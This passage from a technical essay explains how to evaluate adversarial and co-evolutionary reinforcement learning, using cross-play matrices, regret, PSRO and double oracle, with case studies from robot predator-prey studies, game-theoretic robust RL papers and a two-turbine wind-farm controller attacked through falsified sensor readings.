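Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four training methods designed to prevent cycles. They again used simulated predators and prey, in an arena 3 metres square. They let the predators' wheels turn only 85% as fast as the prey's so that neither side would win completely. Each method had 10 runs of 75 billion simulated steps.

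- Archive saves the best robot of every generation and trains against 10 opponents drawn at random from all those saved.
- Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 robots. It makes room by removing robots that do no better than another saved robot against opponents from any stage of training.
- Archive* trains 10 separate lines of robots on each side and puts their best members into a shared archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
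- Generalist has no archive. It keeps 80 robots on each side, trains copies of 10 of them against 10 opponents, and then tests the copies against all 80. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better in this wider test.

Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into 10 phases and held a master tournament between robots from the start of training and from each phase. All four methods improved overall, but only Generalist improved in every phase. The other three sometimes got worse, though less often than they improved. These results explain an apparent contradiction in the paper's abstract, which reports that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term and also that Generalist is the only one capable of producing it.

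A further comparison supports the same conclusion. It tested whether the final robots' scores kept rising against opponents from successively earlier phases. With Archive and Maxsolve*, scores rose consistently only over the last four phases. With Archive*, they did so over the last three for predators and the last five for prey, and with Generalist over all ten. Because the final robots stay the same throughout this test, the predators' scores reflect the improvement of the prey, and vice versa.

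Nolfi and Pagliuca then took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and played all the predators against all the prey. The average scores were:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the others on both sides. Archive* was also better than Archive, while Archive and Maxsolve* did not differ significantly. Since most opponents came from other runs, Generalist's result is good evidence that its final robots cope better with unfamiliar opponents.

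The matrix is weaker evidence of progress over time, because it includes only robots from the end of training. The phase-by-phase results use opponents from the robots' own runs and are averaged over ten runs, so gains in some runs may offset a setback in another. Playing robots from every phase against a fixed set of opponents from other runs would have measured global progress more directly.

Global progress in this study also means a better average, so a controller can make progress and still have serious weaknesses. One of the Generalist predators was effective against most prey but failed against one whose back-and-forth movement made the predator spin on the spot. An attacker would need only that one opponent, so a controller that improves steadily on average still needs a test of its worst case.

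### Forgetting, stalled learning and dominance

Forgetting often causes a cycle. Stanley and Miikkulainen illustrate this with a robot that avoids collisions by going left. When its opponent starts to block that side, the robot learns to go right but loses the ability to go left, so it fails as soon as the opponent switches back. If it had kept the old skill while learning the new one, it could have avoided both attacks.

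A tester can use a matrix of generations to measure forgetting. Controller n's forgetting against adversary m is the best score that any controller up to generation n achieved against m, minus controller n's own score. In the crosswind game, controller 2 scores 0 against adversary 1 and controller 3 scores −4, so controller 3 has forgotten 4 points. If the scores are noisy, the best of several tends to be too high, so the tester should rerun the old controller before concluding that the later one forgot anything.

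In one run by Miconi and Channon, the champion of generation 110 in one population could beat every opposing champion in the run's table, including those from much later generations. Training replaced it because a new individual did even better against the current opponent. The other population soon evolved a strategy that beat the replacement and its successors, although the discarded champion would have beaten that strategy too. Keeping old policies, and testing them again before discarding them, protects against this kind of loss.

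A plateau can also mean that learning has stalled because one side is too strong for the other to learn from. Coevolution researchers call this disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock give the example of evaders that discover a hiding place no current pursuer can find. Every hiding evader scores 100% and every pursuer scores 0%, so the scores no longer distinguish better pursuers from worse ones. Both sides then drift until a chance change produces a different result. In Cartlidge and Bullock's irregular rock-paper-scissors cycle, one population's best player kept losing with rock from generation 23 until it found scissors in generation 37.

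Reinforcement learning has the same problem when nothing the controller tries changes its return, for example when a walker falls immediately in every episode. The diagonal is then flat and low, and returns hardly vary between episodes. Bader-Natal and Pollack warn that a table of each generation's best individuals is not enough to detect such failures. They propose averaging the results of all individuals instead, and comparing the newest population with the oldest one on record. If each generation has only one controller, the spread of returns between episodes gives some of the same information.

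Finally, one side may have found a strategy that the other cannot counter. An adversary with too much force can defeat any controller, and a controller may become so good that no permitted disturbance does it much harm. Unlike when learning has stalled, better training would not help the losing side.

The matrix may not show which of the two has happened, because in both cases the late adversaries defeat every saved controller. A conventional controller that can handle those adversaries proves that a counter exists. If no conventional controller can, the tester can freeze the strongest adversary and train new controllers against it, starting with a weakened version and restoring its strength in stages. If one succeeds, the original controller had stalled. Failure is less informative, because the new controllers may have stalled too.

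### Training curves in a recent paper

Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, RACER, with earlier ones on four simulated tasks, with five seeds and 200 rounds of alternating training per method. All but one of their tests kept the adversaries fixed.

An appendix plots each controller's return against its own adversary during training. RACER's curves rise steadily, which Wu and colleagues interpret as robustness against a strengthening adversary. The curves are not enough to show this on their own, because they would also rise if the adversary stayed the same or became weaker. RACER gives particular reason for caution because it reduces the adversary's reward in risky states, which discourages some of the most harmful attacks. Comparing the curves of different methods is also unreliable, because each controller faces a different adversary.

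The main training curves avoid this problem. Every five rounds, the researchers removed the adversary and averaged the controller's return over a fixed range of physical conditions, such as different masses and frictions. Each controller faced the same test at every stage, so a rising curve does indicate better average performance under altered physics. That average may be a poor guide to how the controller performs against the worst attack in the adversary class.

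For the final test, the researchers froze each controller and trained an adversary against it. The table gives the average returns for RACER and the methods of Pinto et al. and Reddi et al. Ordinary training had no adversary, so its figures are returns without an attack.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 299.9 | 190.1 | 310.1 | 498.5 |
| Pinto and colleagues | 257.7 | 153.4 | 268.1 | 497.8 |
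| Reddi and colleagues | 253.5 | 145.3 | 292.9 | 498.3 |
| Ordinary training, no attack | 260.9 | 119.1 | 275.0 | 498.5 |

RACER has the highest return on every task, but the margins are uncertain. On the walker it leads the method of Pinto and colleagues by 42 points, with a standard error of about 31 based on the spread between seeds. On pole balancing, the three controllers do as well under attack as the ordinary one does without an attack. Either all three had become almost immune to the permitted pushes, or the adversaries were too weak to do any harm.

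A matrix of generations would help to separate these explanations. Saving the controller and the adversary every 20 rounds gives 10 of each, or 100 pairings per seed. At 10 episodes per pairing, the matrix would take 1,000 episodes, half as many as one training run. The columns would show whether later controllers did better against the same adversary, and the rows would show whether later adversaries were stronger against the same controller.

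## Equilibrium among the tested policies and in the full game

A cross-play matrix is a small game, and solving it gives an equilibrium, as in the calculation of game-weighted scores. For controllers A, B and C, the equilibrium mixes B with a little C on one side and two adversaries on the other, with an expected score of 62.19. Neither side can do better by switching to another policy in the matrix. This doesn't establish convergence in the full game, which contains every policy the two sides could use. The matrix covers only three controllers and four adversaries, and one side may be able to do better with a policy that is missing from it.

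### Regret inside the matrix and in the full game

Let σ be a mixture of controllers, τ a mixture of adversaries, and J(σ, τ) their expected score. Each side's regret is what it could gain by switching while the other stays put:

controller's regret = max over p of J(p, τ) − J(σ, τ)

adversary's regret = J(σ, τ) − min over q of J(σ, q)

If p and q range only over the matrix's rows and columns, this is regret inside the matrix, which is 0 for both sides at the matrix's equilibrium by definition. If they range over all permitted policies, it is regret in the full game, which can be much larger.

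The adversary's full-game regret is the amount by which the matrix overstates the controller mixture's true worst-case score. The controller's regret is how much a new controller could gain against the current adversaries. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) separates two similar errors for a program that hands out limited resources. The response gap is how much the program's worst-case value is overstated when the adversary doesn't find the most damaging response. The allocation gap is how far the program's true worst-case value lies below the best achievable. Improving the program can widen the response gap, because the adversary then has to learn to play against a new opponent.

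### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle method extends a matrix until its equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced it in 2003 for robust planning, as Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues recount in *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey. It works as follows:

1. Start with at least one policy on each side and fill in the matrix.
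2. Solve the matrix for an equilibrium.
3. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture among all permitted policies.
4. If neither response improves on the equilibrium score, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the matrix, fill in the new cells and go back to step 2.

In the crosswind game, starting from the controller a = 1 and the wind w = 1, the method takes four rounds:

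| Round | Controllers | Adversaries | Equilibrium score | Controller's full-game regret | Adversary's full-game regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, −1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret inside the matrix is 0 in every round. In round 3, both sides mix their two options evenly. The best response to the mixture of winds is a = 0, which alternating training against the latest opponent never reached.

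As with B and C, the mixture in round 3 is more robust than its members. The even mixture of a = 1 and a = −1 has a true worst case of −2, compared with −4 for each controller alone.

With finitely many policies, double oracle always ends at a full-game equilibrium, because every round that doesn't end the search adds a new policy, but it may have to add every policy first. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some types of game. They also note that the full-game regret of the equilibrium of the matrix can rise from one round to the next, in the worst case until the last round.

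Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adapt the method to games too large for exact calculation. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the framework in their 2017 paper on joint policy correlation. PSRO estimates the matrix's cells by simulation, trains the responses with reinforcement learning, and lets the experimenter choose which mixture the new policies train against. The mixture can be the matrix's equilibrium or an even mixture of all policies added so far, which reproduces an older method called fictitious play. A third option, projected replicator dynamics (PRD), gives every saved policy at least a small probability.

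Alternatives exist because a policy trained against the exact equilibrium may overfit to it. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) stopped the search for an equilibrium early and trained new policies against the approximate result. Across several games, these approximate equilibria tended to have lower full-game regret than the exact ones. In Leduc poker, the miniature poker game used in earlier tests, their version of PSRO reached low regret faster than double oracle, fictitious play or PRD.

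### A three-strategy game

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Both players have the same three strategies. The table shows the row player's score, and the column player receives the negative of that score.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
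| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the matrix contains only strategies 1 and 3. Strategy 3 beats strategy 1 by 3 points and draws with itself, so at equilibrium both players use strategy 3, and regret inside the matrix is 0. But strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2 points, so each player's regret in the full game is 2, for a total of 4. Strategy 2 also narrowly beats strategy 1, and at the full game's equilibrium both players use strategy 2.

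The equilibrium among the tested strategies can even be the worst of them in the full game. In a second example, the row player's scores are (0, −1, −2), (1, 0, −5) and (2, 5, 0). If only strategies 1 and 2 are tested, strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point and is the equilibrium. In the full game, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 5 points and strategy 1 by 2. The total regret is therefore 10 if both players use strategy 2 and 4 if both use strategy 1.

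### Scoring every method by the same rule

Researchers usually compare versions of PSRO by taking one profile (a mixture of policies for each side) from each method's matrix and measuring its regret. Wang and colleagues found that earlier studies often chose the profile with the same rule that guided training, so double oracle was scored on its equilibrium and fictitious play on its uniform mixture. Scoring the methods by different rules can make the comparison misleading.

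Suppose double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1 in the first three-strategy game. Each adds strategy 3, the best response to strategy 1, so their matrices are identical. Double oracle's equilibrium has a total regret of 4. Fictitious play mixes strategies 1 and 3 evenly, and each player can gain 1.5 points by switching to the best response, so its total regret is 3. Fictitious play looks better, although both methods have found the same strategies. In the next round, fictitious play adds strategy 3 again, and its regret falls to about 2.7 although its matrix contains no new strategy. Double oracle adds strategy 2 in that round, and its regret falls to 0.

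The effect also appeared in larger games. In a random game with 100 strategies per player, fictitious play seemed to be ahead for about 30 rounds when each method was judged by its own rule. In Kuhn poker, which is even smaller than Leduc poker, the error was the opposite. Fictitious play's even mixture still had regret well above zero after a hundred rounds, while the equilibrium of the same matrix had much less. Its own rule made the method's progress look slow when it had already found the important strategies.

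On Leduc poker, PRD clearly beat double oracle when each method used its own rule. When both used the equilibrium rule, there was almost no difference. When both used PRD's rule, PRD did better later in training, but by less than when each used its own. Methods therefore need to be compared under the same rule, but the result still depends on which rule is chosen. Wang and colleagues recommend the available rule that finds the lowest regret.

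### The minimum-regret profile

The ideal rule would pick the minimum-regret constrained profile, which has the lowest full-game regret of any profile the matrix allows. If both players in the matrix with strategies 1 and 3 use strategy 1 with probability p, switching to strategy 2 gains a player 2 − 1.9p and switching to strategy 3 gains 3p. Each player's regret is the larger of these gains. It is lowest at p ≈ 0.41, where both gains are about 1.22. The total regret is then 2.45, compared with 4 at the equilibrium.

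This minimum cannot rise as the matrix grows, because the old mixtures remain available. It reaches 0 exactly when the matrix contains a full-game equilibrium. In a test of controllers, the controller's half of the profile is the mixture of saved controllers with the highest true worst-case score.

Finding the mixture of tested policies with the lowest regret in the full game takes a lot of computation, because measuring the regret of a single mixture requires a best response from the full game, and the search has to try many mixtures. Wang and colleagues could do this for Kuhn poker. In five random sets of five strategies, the best mixtures they found had an average regret of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the equilibria among the same strategies.

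They also tried a shortcut for larger games, which finds one best response to each saved policy and averages the results. This takes one search per policy instead of thousands, but it gives only an upper bound on regret. For the even mixture of a = 1 and a = −1 in the crosswind game, the shortcut would give a worst case of −4 instead of −2, because no single wind is worst for both controllers.

### Pooling the policies of all methods

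When researchers cannot compute exact best responses, they often combine the policies from all methods and seeds into one large matrix and measure regret there. This gives only a lower bound on full-game regret, since a policy outside the matrix might gain more. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between this bound and full-game regret differs across methods, so the bound may not rank the methods correctly.

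In a test on Leduc poker, where exact best responses can be calculated, double oracle, PRD and fictitious play were each run with three seeds. The combined game included 150 strategies per player from every run, for a total of 1,350 per player. Fictitious play had the highest regret when measured exactly but low regret in the combined game, which therefore ranked the methods incorrectly. This is likely because fictitious play trains against a broad mixture, so the other methods' strategies had trouble exploiting its policies, while the exact best response did not.

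The same problem arises in the second three-strategy game. Suppose one method produces strategy 1 and another produces strategy 2. In the pooled matrix, strategy 2 has no regret and strategy 1 loses to it by 1 point, so the second method looks better. But once strategy 3 is available, strategy 2 is easier to exploit than strategy 1.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this by training new best responses to the profiles under test, adding them to the combined game, and re-estimating every entry from 1,000 simulations. The measured regret is still a lower bound, but every method now faces opponents trained specifically against it.

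### GRAD

In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO directly to a controller and an adversary, and called their version GRAD. They limited the size of each disturbance and how much it could change from one step to the next. The limit on change was usually a fifth of the limit on size. A disturbance that keeps pushing in one direction can be harder to balance against than one that alternates.

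They proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium under certain assumptions. Let ε be the total full-game regret they will accept. Suppose every trained response comes within ε/4 of the best possible one, and training stops when the two sides' measured gains add up to less than ε/2. The true gains can exceed the measured ones by at most ε/4 on each side, so the total regret is below ε. They assume episodes of limited length and a fixed number of discrete actions, so there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add and training must eventually stop. The number of policies can still be very large. For example, a controller with two actions and 20 possible observations has 2²⁰, or about a million.

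This theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because the simulated robots have continuous actions and nobody knows how close the trained responses came to the best ones. In the crosswind game, the adversary that got stuck at w = 1 missed the true worst case of a = 0.5 by 2 points, whereas the theorem would allow a shortfall of only 0.25 if ε were 1.

The evidence for GRAD's robustness comes instead from adversaries trained from scratch against each finished controller. Liang and colleagues trained ten controllers per method and reported the one with the median robustness. When the adversary disturbed sensor readings under the limit on change, GRAD's average return over five robots was 45% higher than the strongest earlier method's. When the adversary disturbed a simulated humanoid's actions, GRAD's lead was 40% with the limit and 17% without it. Longer training may explain some of these gains,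 since GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while one group of baselines trained for 2 or 10 million.

These returns can be used to compare controllers, but they do not measure how close GRAD came to an equilibrium. Measuring that would require comparing the score at the matrix's equilibrium with the score of the same controller mixture against the new adversaries, and also training new controllers against the adversary mixture.

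### PATROL

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) kept a small pool of policies on each side instead of a growing matrix. In every round, each policy trained for a while against the opposing policy that did best against it. The experiments used two policies per side.

Their convergence theorem assumes a bounded learning rate and a smooth, differentiable estimate of the expected return. The bound on the learning rate matters even in the crosswind game. Suppose the pool contains the corrections 1 and −1 and the winds 1 and −1. The strongest opponent of a = 1 is w = −1, so a full best response would change that controller to a = −1. The other controller would likewise change to a = 1, and the two would swap places in every round without reaching a = 0. If they move in small steps, both drift towards 0 and stay near it. Exact best responses, which double oracle needs, would prevent convergence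 here.

Guo and colleagues tested PATROL on seven toy games and report that it reached the known equilibrium in all of them, unlike self-play and fictitious play. One of these equilibria does not hold for the game as printed. The first player chooses x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³ and the second chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. The listed equilibrium, x = 6 and y = 0, gives −108, but the first player could lower this to −147,500 by switching to x = −50. The point is stable only against small changes in x, which is all that gradual training explores. Another listed equilibrium lies outside its game's stated range, so the table may contain misprints.

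The equilibrium was unknown in six larger games, including robot contests and StarCraft II, so Guo and colleagues played PATROL's policies against those from self-play and interpreted the results as evidence of convergence. In the robot game Kick-And-Defend, PATROL's first player won 56% of games against PATROL's second player and 85% against the second player trained by self-play. PATROL's second player was therefore the stronger opponent, as expected near an equilibrium. The same pattern held for both players in all six games.

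This tests regret within a very small matrix. In the three-strategy game, strategy 3 would pass the same test when compared with strategy 1. The pattern shows that the self-play policies can't exploit PATROL's, which rules out one way of being far from equilibrium, but other policies might still exploit them.

The researchers' other test is stronger because it uses attackers from outside the matrix. They trained new attackers against each policy with two methods. On average, no group of new attackers beat a PATROL policy more often than that policy's original PATROL opponent did. Attackers trained against self-play policies did win more often than the original opponents, though the difference was unclear in one sumo contest, where such attacks rarely work against any policy. However, Guo and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defender, so better-tuned attackers might have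 beaten some PATROL policies more often.

Theorems of this kind remain common in adversarial training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that alternating training converges to a unique equilibrium if every update is exact. The proof also relies on a penalty that discourages the adversary from concentrating fully on the most harmful scenarios, so the equilibrium belongs to a softened version of the game. Such a result is a good reason to try a method, but only measurements from a particular training run can show whether that run has converged.

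### Recent work on when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses to limit computing time. Reaching that number does not show whether the process has converged.

A second rule is to stop when the equilibrium score of the matrix barely changes. On its own, this rule would fail immediately in the three-strategy game, where the equilibrium score is 0 in every round because both players have the same options. Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, also required that no new attacker had entered the matrix. In their game, attackers choose among three hand-written ways of moving around a map, and the defence chooses which parts of the map each defender can see. The researchers could test all three attackers, so the attackers' regret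 was known apart from sampling error. The defence had too many options to test them all, so the researchers used a neural network to search for good ones.

On a map with 100 locations, the method cut the average number of captured flags from 1.30 to 0.60 for one type of defender. In some trials it found no improvement, and Frost and colleagues could not always tell whether none existed or the network had failed to find one. If a defence allows 0 captures, no better defence is possible. Likewise, a controller that earns the highest possible return against every permitted adversary needs no further training, but few real tasks allow this.

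A third rule uses values that the program has already learned. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, describes a test that compares the estimated value of the best action with that of the action taken in each situation visited during training. Training stops when the average difference is below 0.1. In the experiments, this average was a fairly tight upper bound on the true gap, but the bound requires accurate value estimates and training data that cover at least 80% of the reachable situations. A robot with continuous positions and speeds can reach infinitely many situations, and a damaging attack may lead to ones that were never visited in training.

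The most direct stopping rule is to estimate full-game regret by training new best responses. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes regret as a common basis for stopping but notes that it can be calculated exactly only in small, discrete games. In other games, the test tends to stop training too early because poorly trained responses make the measured regret too low.

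Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for any rule that chooses training opponents from the matrix's scores alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even with exact best responses. To avoid this in every game, a method needs information from outside the matrix. Their method trains several candidate policies in each round. For each candidate, it estimates the full-game regret of the minimum-regret profile after adding that policy, averaged over the two players, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate.

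In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, the method's estimated regret after 154 million steps was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the usual equilibrium rule. Halfway through training, the method's estimate was 0.056, and at the next measurement it was 0.084. True minimum regret cannot rise when a method only adds policies, so at least one of these two estimates was off by at least 0.014. A stopping threshold of 0.06 would have ended training at the halfway measurement but not at the next one.

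For a matrix of controllers, a reasonable version of this test trains several new adversaries against the controller mixture and several new controllers against the adversary mixture, then measures the gains on fresh episodes. It helps to check first that the training can find weaknesses at all, for example by removing the strongest adversary from the matrix, solving the matrix again, and seeing whether training against the new controller mixture produces an adversary that does at least as much harm as the removed one. Small gains in the real test mean little unless it does. If the training passes this check and the gains are small, the two mixtures form what Frans Oliehoek and colleagues called a resource-bounded equilibrium in 2019, meaning that nobody has found a policy that does better against the opposing mixture with the computation available.

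## A wind-farm controller tested this way

Quick and colleagues used most of these tools in their wind-farm study, an April 2026 preprint. They trained controllers and adversaries in three ways, played them against each other, and compared the best of each in a final matrix. Under the worst attack in that matrix, the winning controller produced 7.9% more power than a farm with no steering. Under its own worst attack, a controller trained with random noise produced 39% less than the unsteered farm.

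### Two turbines and a wake

A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. A second turbine in that wake produces less power and bears heavier loads. *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator that the study used and explains the usual remedy, wake steering. The operator turns the front turbine slightly out of the wind so that its wake passes beside the next one. The front turbine loses some power, but the one behind can gain more than that.

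The study's farm has only two turbines, one behind the other. A central controller receives measurements of wind speed, wind direction, power and yaw (the direction in which each turbine points) and decides how the turbines should turn. Its reward depends on how the farm's power P compares with P₀, the power of the same farm without steering. As a percentage, the score is

100 × (P − P₀) / P₀.

Suppose the front turbine produces 100 units and the rear one 50 when neither is steered. If steering changes these to 94 and 74, the total rises from 150 to 168 and the score is +12%. If a misled controller turns both turbines too far and they produce 60 and 45, the score is −30%.

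A controller that never steers scores 0 against every adversary, so zero has a clear meaning on this scale, unlike in most of the robot tasks described earlier. An operator can get a worst case of 0 by not steering, without any training. A controller whose worst case is below 0 may still be worth using if attacks are rare, but against a determined attacker the operator would do better to switch steering off.

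The adversary falsifies the measurements before they reach the controller. It can shift the measured wind speed by up to 4 m/s and the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees, and can falsify the power and yaw readings. These errors may represent faulty sensors or a hacker who has broken into the link between the turbines and the central controller.

Ten degrees is a large shift in this task. If the turbines stand five rotor diameters apart, a 10-degree change in wind direction moves the wake sideways by 5 × tan 10°, or 0.88 diameters, at the rear turbine. Suppose the wake actually passes slightly to the left of that turbine, so the best plan is to push it further left. With a 10-degree shift, the adversary can make the wake appear to pass on the right. The controller then pushes it right, onto the turbine, because the adversary has reversed a direction, as it does in the crosswind game.

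An adversary can also exploit delay. With 80-metre rotors and the same spacing, a wake moving at 10 m/s takes 40 seconds to reach the rear turbine, so the effect of turning the front turbine doesn't show up there until then. An adversary that changes its false readings in the meantime can make a good decision look bad.

### Three training schemes

The controller trained with random noise provides a comparison. Its false readings came from a fixed random procedure that did not respond to what it did. Quick and colleagues call this procedural noise. The other controllers trained with an adversary in one of three ways:

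- In the arms race, the two sides take turns. A controller trains against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trains against that controller, and so on.
- In the second scheme, each new policy trains against a growing pool of earlier opponents, which should stop it from forgetting how to handle them.
- In simultaneous self-play, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing.

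In the wind-farm study, the arms race did better than the pool. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the crosswind game, where taking turns led to an endless cycle and training against both winds did not.

There are several possible reasons. A neural network that trains for a limited time moves only partway towards a best response, which can damp the cycle. A pool divides the controller's practice among many opponents, some of them weak, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that this had hurt their largest populations. The arms race may also have benefited from a lucky random seed. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

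### The matrix and its summary plots

Quick and colleagues numbered the successive controllers and adversaries and played them against each other to fill a cross-play matrix. They added a column with clean sensors, a column with random sensor noise and a row for a conventional controller. Each cell is the average over the same five wind episodes. They summarised the results in five kinds of plot.

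One plot shows the diagonal of the cross-play matrix, where each controller faces the adversary of its own generation. Quick and colleagues write that a plateau here should indicate convergence, but they also expect that none of their schemes will converge. Their expectation is safer to rely on than a plateau, because the diagonal can stay flat while both sides cycle or improve together. It also justifies their search for the best controller among all the saved ones, since there is no particular reason to prefer the last one if training does not converge.

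The clean column gives each controller's ordinary performance. Every controller faces the same test there, so a fall from one generation to the next means that training for robustness has made the controller worse at steering with accurate sensors. A controller's clean score can stay the same, however, while the controller becomes easier to attack.

The conventional controller's row likewise allows a comparison of the adversaries, because they all face the same unchanging opponent. But this controller's design prevents it from falling below the no-steering baseline. Suppose one adversary could reduce an unprotected controller's score to −10% and another could reduce it to −40%. Both might leave the conventional controller at 0, so they would look equally strong. A flat line in this plot may therefore mean that the controller's score can't go any lower, rather than that the adversaries have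 stopped improving.

The last two plots show the row and column averages, which depend on which controllers and adversaries are in the matrix. For example, weak early adversaries raise every controller's average, especially those of controllers that do well when barely disturbed.

The noise column has no separate plot. The noise-trained controller has an advantage in this column because it trained on that kind of disturbance, just as the other controllers have an advantage on the diagonal.

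### The final comparison

For the final matrix, Quick and colleagues took the strongest controllers and adversaries from each scheme and added the noise-trained controller. The chosen arms-race controller produced 7.9% more than the unsteered farm when facing the adversary that harmed it most. The other worst cases they report are 32% below the unsteered farm and, for the noise-trained controller, 39% below.

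The −32% score must belong to another controller that had trained against adversaries, because the conventional controller cannot fall below 0. That score is only 7 points better than the result for random noise. Training with an adversary was evidently not enough to make a controller robust, and the benefit depended on the scheme or on the particular run.

Quick and colleagues also examined how the controllers responded to one of the self-play adversaries, number 6. Among other false signals, this adversary made the rear turbine's power read zero. The noise-trained controller turned the turbines so far out of the wind that real machines would probably have broken. Against the same adversary, arms-race controller 7 produced 15.76% more power than the unsteered farm.

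A companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, gives an idea of how bad a loss of 39% is. In it, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a farm of four turbines, without an adversary. Before training, a controller produced about 12% less than the unsteered farm. The farms differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the noise-trained controller lost about three times as much under attack as the untrained one. This suggests that the adversary led the controller to actions that were worse than aimless ones, rather than only hiding useful information from it.

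Part of the loss may come from the lack of a limit on how far a turbine can turn away from the wind. In a common approximation, a turbine's power falls with the cube of the cosine of its angle to the wind, so it loses 17% of its power at 20 degrees and 87.5% at 60 degrees. A limit of 20 degrees would rule out the most extreme responses. It would have to use each turbine's own wind vane, because a falsified direction could add another 10 degrees, and at 30 degrees the turbine loses 35% of its power.

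### Two rankings of the adversaries

The self-play adversaries look strongest by one of the study's averages, but the arms-race adversaries look strongest in the final comparison. Both results can be correct, because an adversary's average depends on the controllers it faces. Some made-up scores illustrate this:

| | Self-play adversary | Arms-race adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play controller | −10% | −20% |
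| Arms-race controller | +10% | +5% |

The arms-race adversary does more harm than the self-play adversary to either controller. Over both controllers, it holds its opponent to an average of −7.5%, compared with 0 for the self-play adversary. If each adversary plays only the controller from its own scheme, the self-play adversary holds its opponent to −10% and the arms-race adversary holds its opponent to +5%. The self-play adversary then looks 15 points stronger, but only because its opponent is weaker.

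The rankings can also differ when every adversary faces the same controllers, because one ranking may use a scheme's average result and another only its strongest adversary. Suppose four self-play adversaries each hold the controllers to an average of −10%, while four arms-race adversaries hold them to +5%, 0%, −5% and −30%. The self-play group has the lower mean, −10% against −7.5%, but the arms-race scheme easily wins a final comparison that includes only the strongest adversary from each group, −30% against −10%.

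The common rows of the final comparison are the better guide for an operator who wants to test a new controller, though they contain only a few controllers.

### What the results support

The best-supported finding is that the noise-trained controller fails. An adversary within the permitted limits reduced its average score to −39%, so its worst case over the five wind episodes is −39% or lower, regardless of how other adversaries perform. This finding applies to this controller in this simulator, and another controller trained with noise might do better.

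The data also support the claim that the arms-race controller withstood the tested attacks much better. The gap between +7.9% and −39% is almost 47 points. If scores varied between wind conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, each five-episode average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 6.3. A 47-point gap would then be far too large to come from the choice of episodes, whereas the 7 points between −32% and −39% could easily be chance.

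The +7.9% figure is much less secure as a worst case, because it is the lowest score against a few finalists and a stronger adversary could lower it. A lower score is more likely if Quick and colleagues picked the finalists by their averages, because that could have excluded a specialised adversary.

A better candidate is the adversary trained right after controller 7 in the arms race. Each new adversary trains against the controller that has just finished its turn, so this one should have practised specifically against controller 7. The score for that pairing would be worth reporting separately, whether or not the adversary reached the final. Even then, a single training run may have missed the controller's main weakness, as the nine rounds of Go training did.

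Averaging over the wind episodes could hide a failure too. For example, scores of +20%, +20%, +15%, +10% and −25.5% average exactly +7.9%. An operator would want to know which wind conditions make the farm lose a quarter of its power, particularly if an attacker can wait for those conditions.

Quick and colleagues also picked each scheme's finalist by its average over adversaries and only then looked at its worst case. As with controllers A, B and C, the controller with the highest average may not have the best worst case, so the scheme behind the −32% may have produced a more robust controller that never reached the final.

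The broadest claim, that an arms race is the best way to train, has the least support. Quick and colleagues themselves warn that results vary widely between seeds and that other seeds will almost certainly give different results. Averaging over wind conditions does not reduce this variation.

It is also unclear whether an operator worried about attacks should choose the learned controller over the conventional one, which is guaranteed to score at least 0 against every permitted adversary. The arms-race controller's lowest score, +7.9%, is higher than that guarantee, but it was measured only against the adversaries in the final. A fair comparison would train adversaries against both controllers and then compare their lowest scores.

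### Further runs

Quick and colleagues have released their training scripts and intermediate results, so other researchers would not have to start from nothing. They also point out that a comparison this extensive would cost too much computation on a large farm, which is a good reason to settle the open questions with two turbines. The following runs would do most to settle them, starting with the cheapest:

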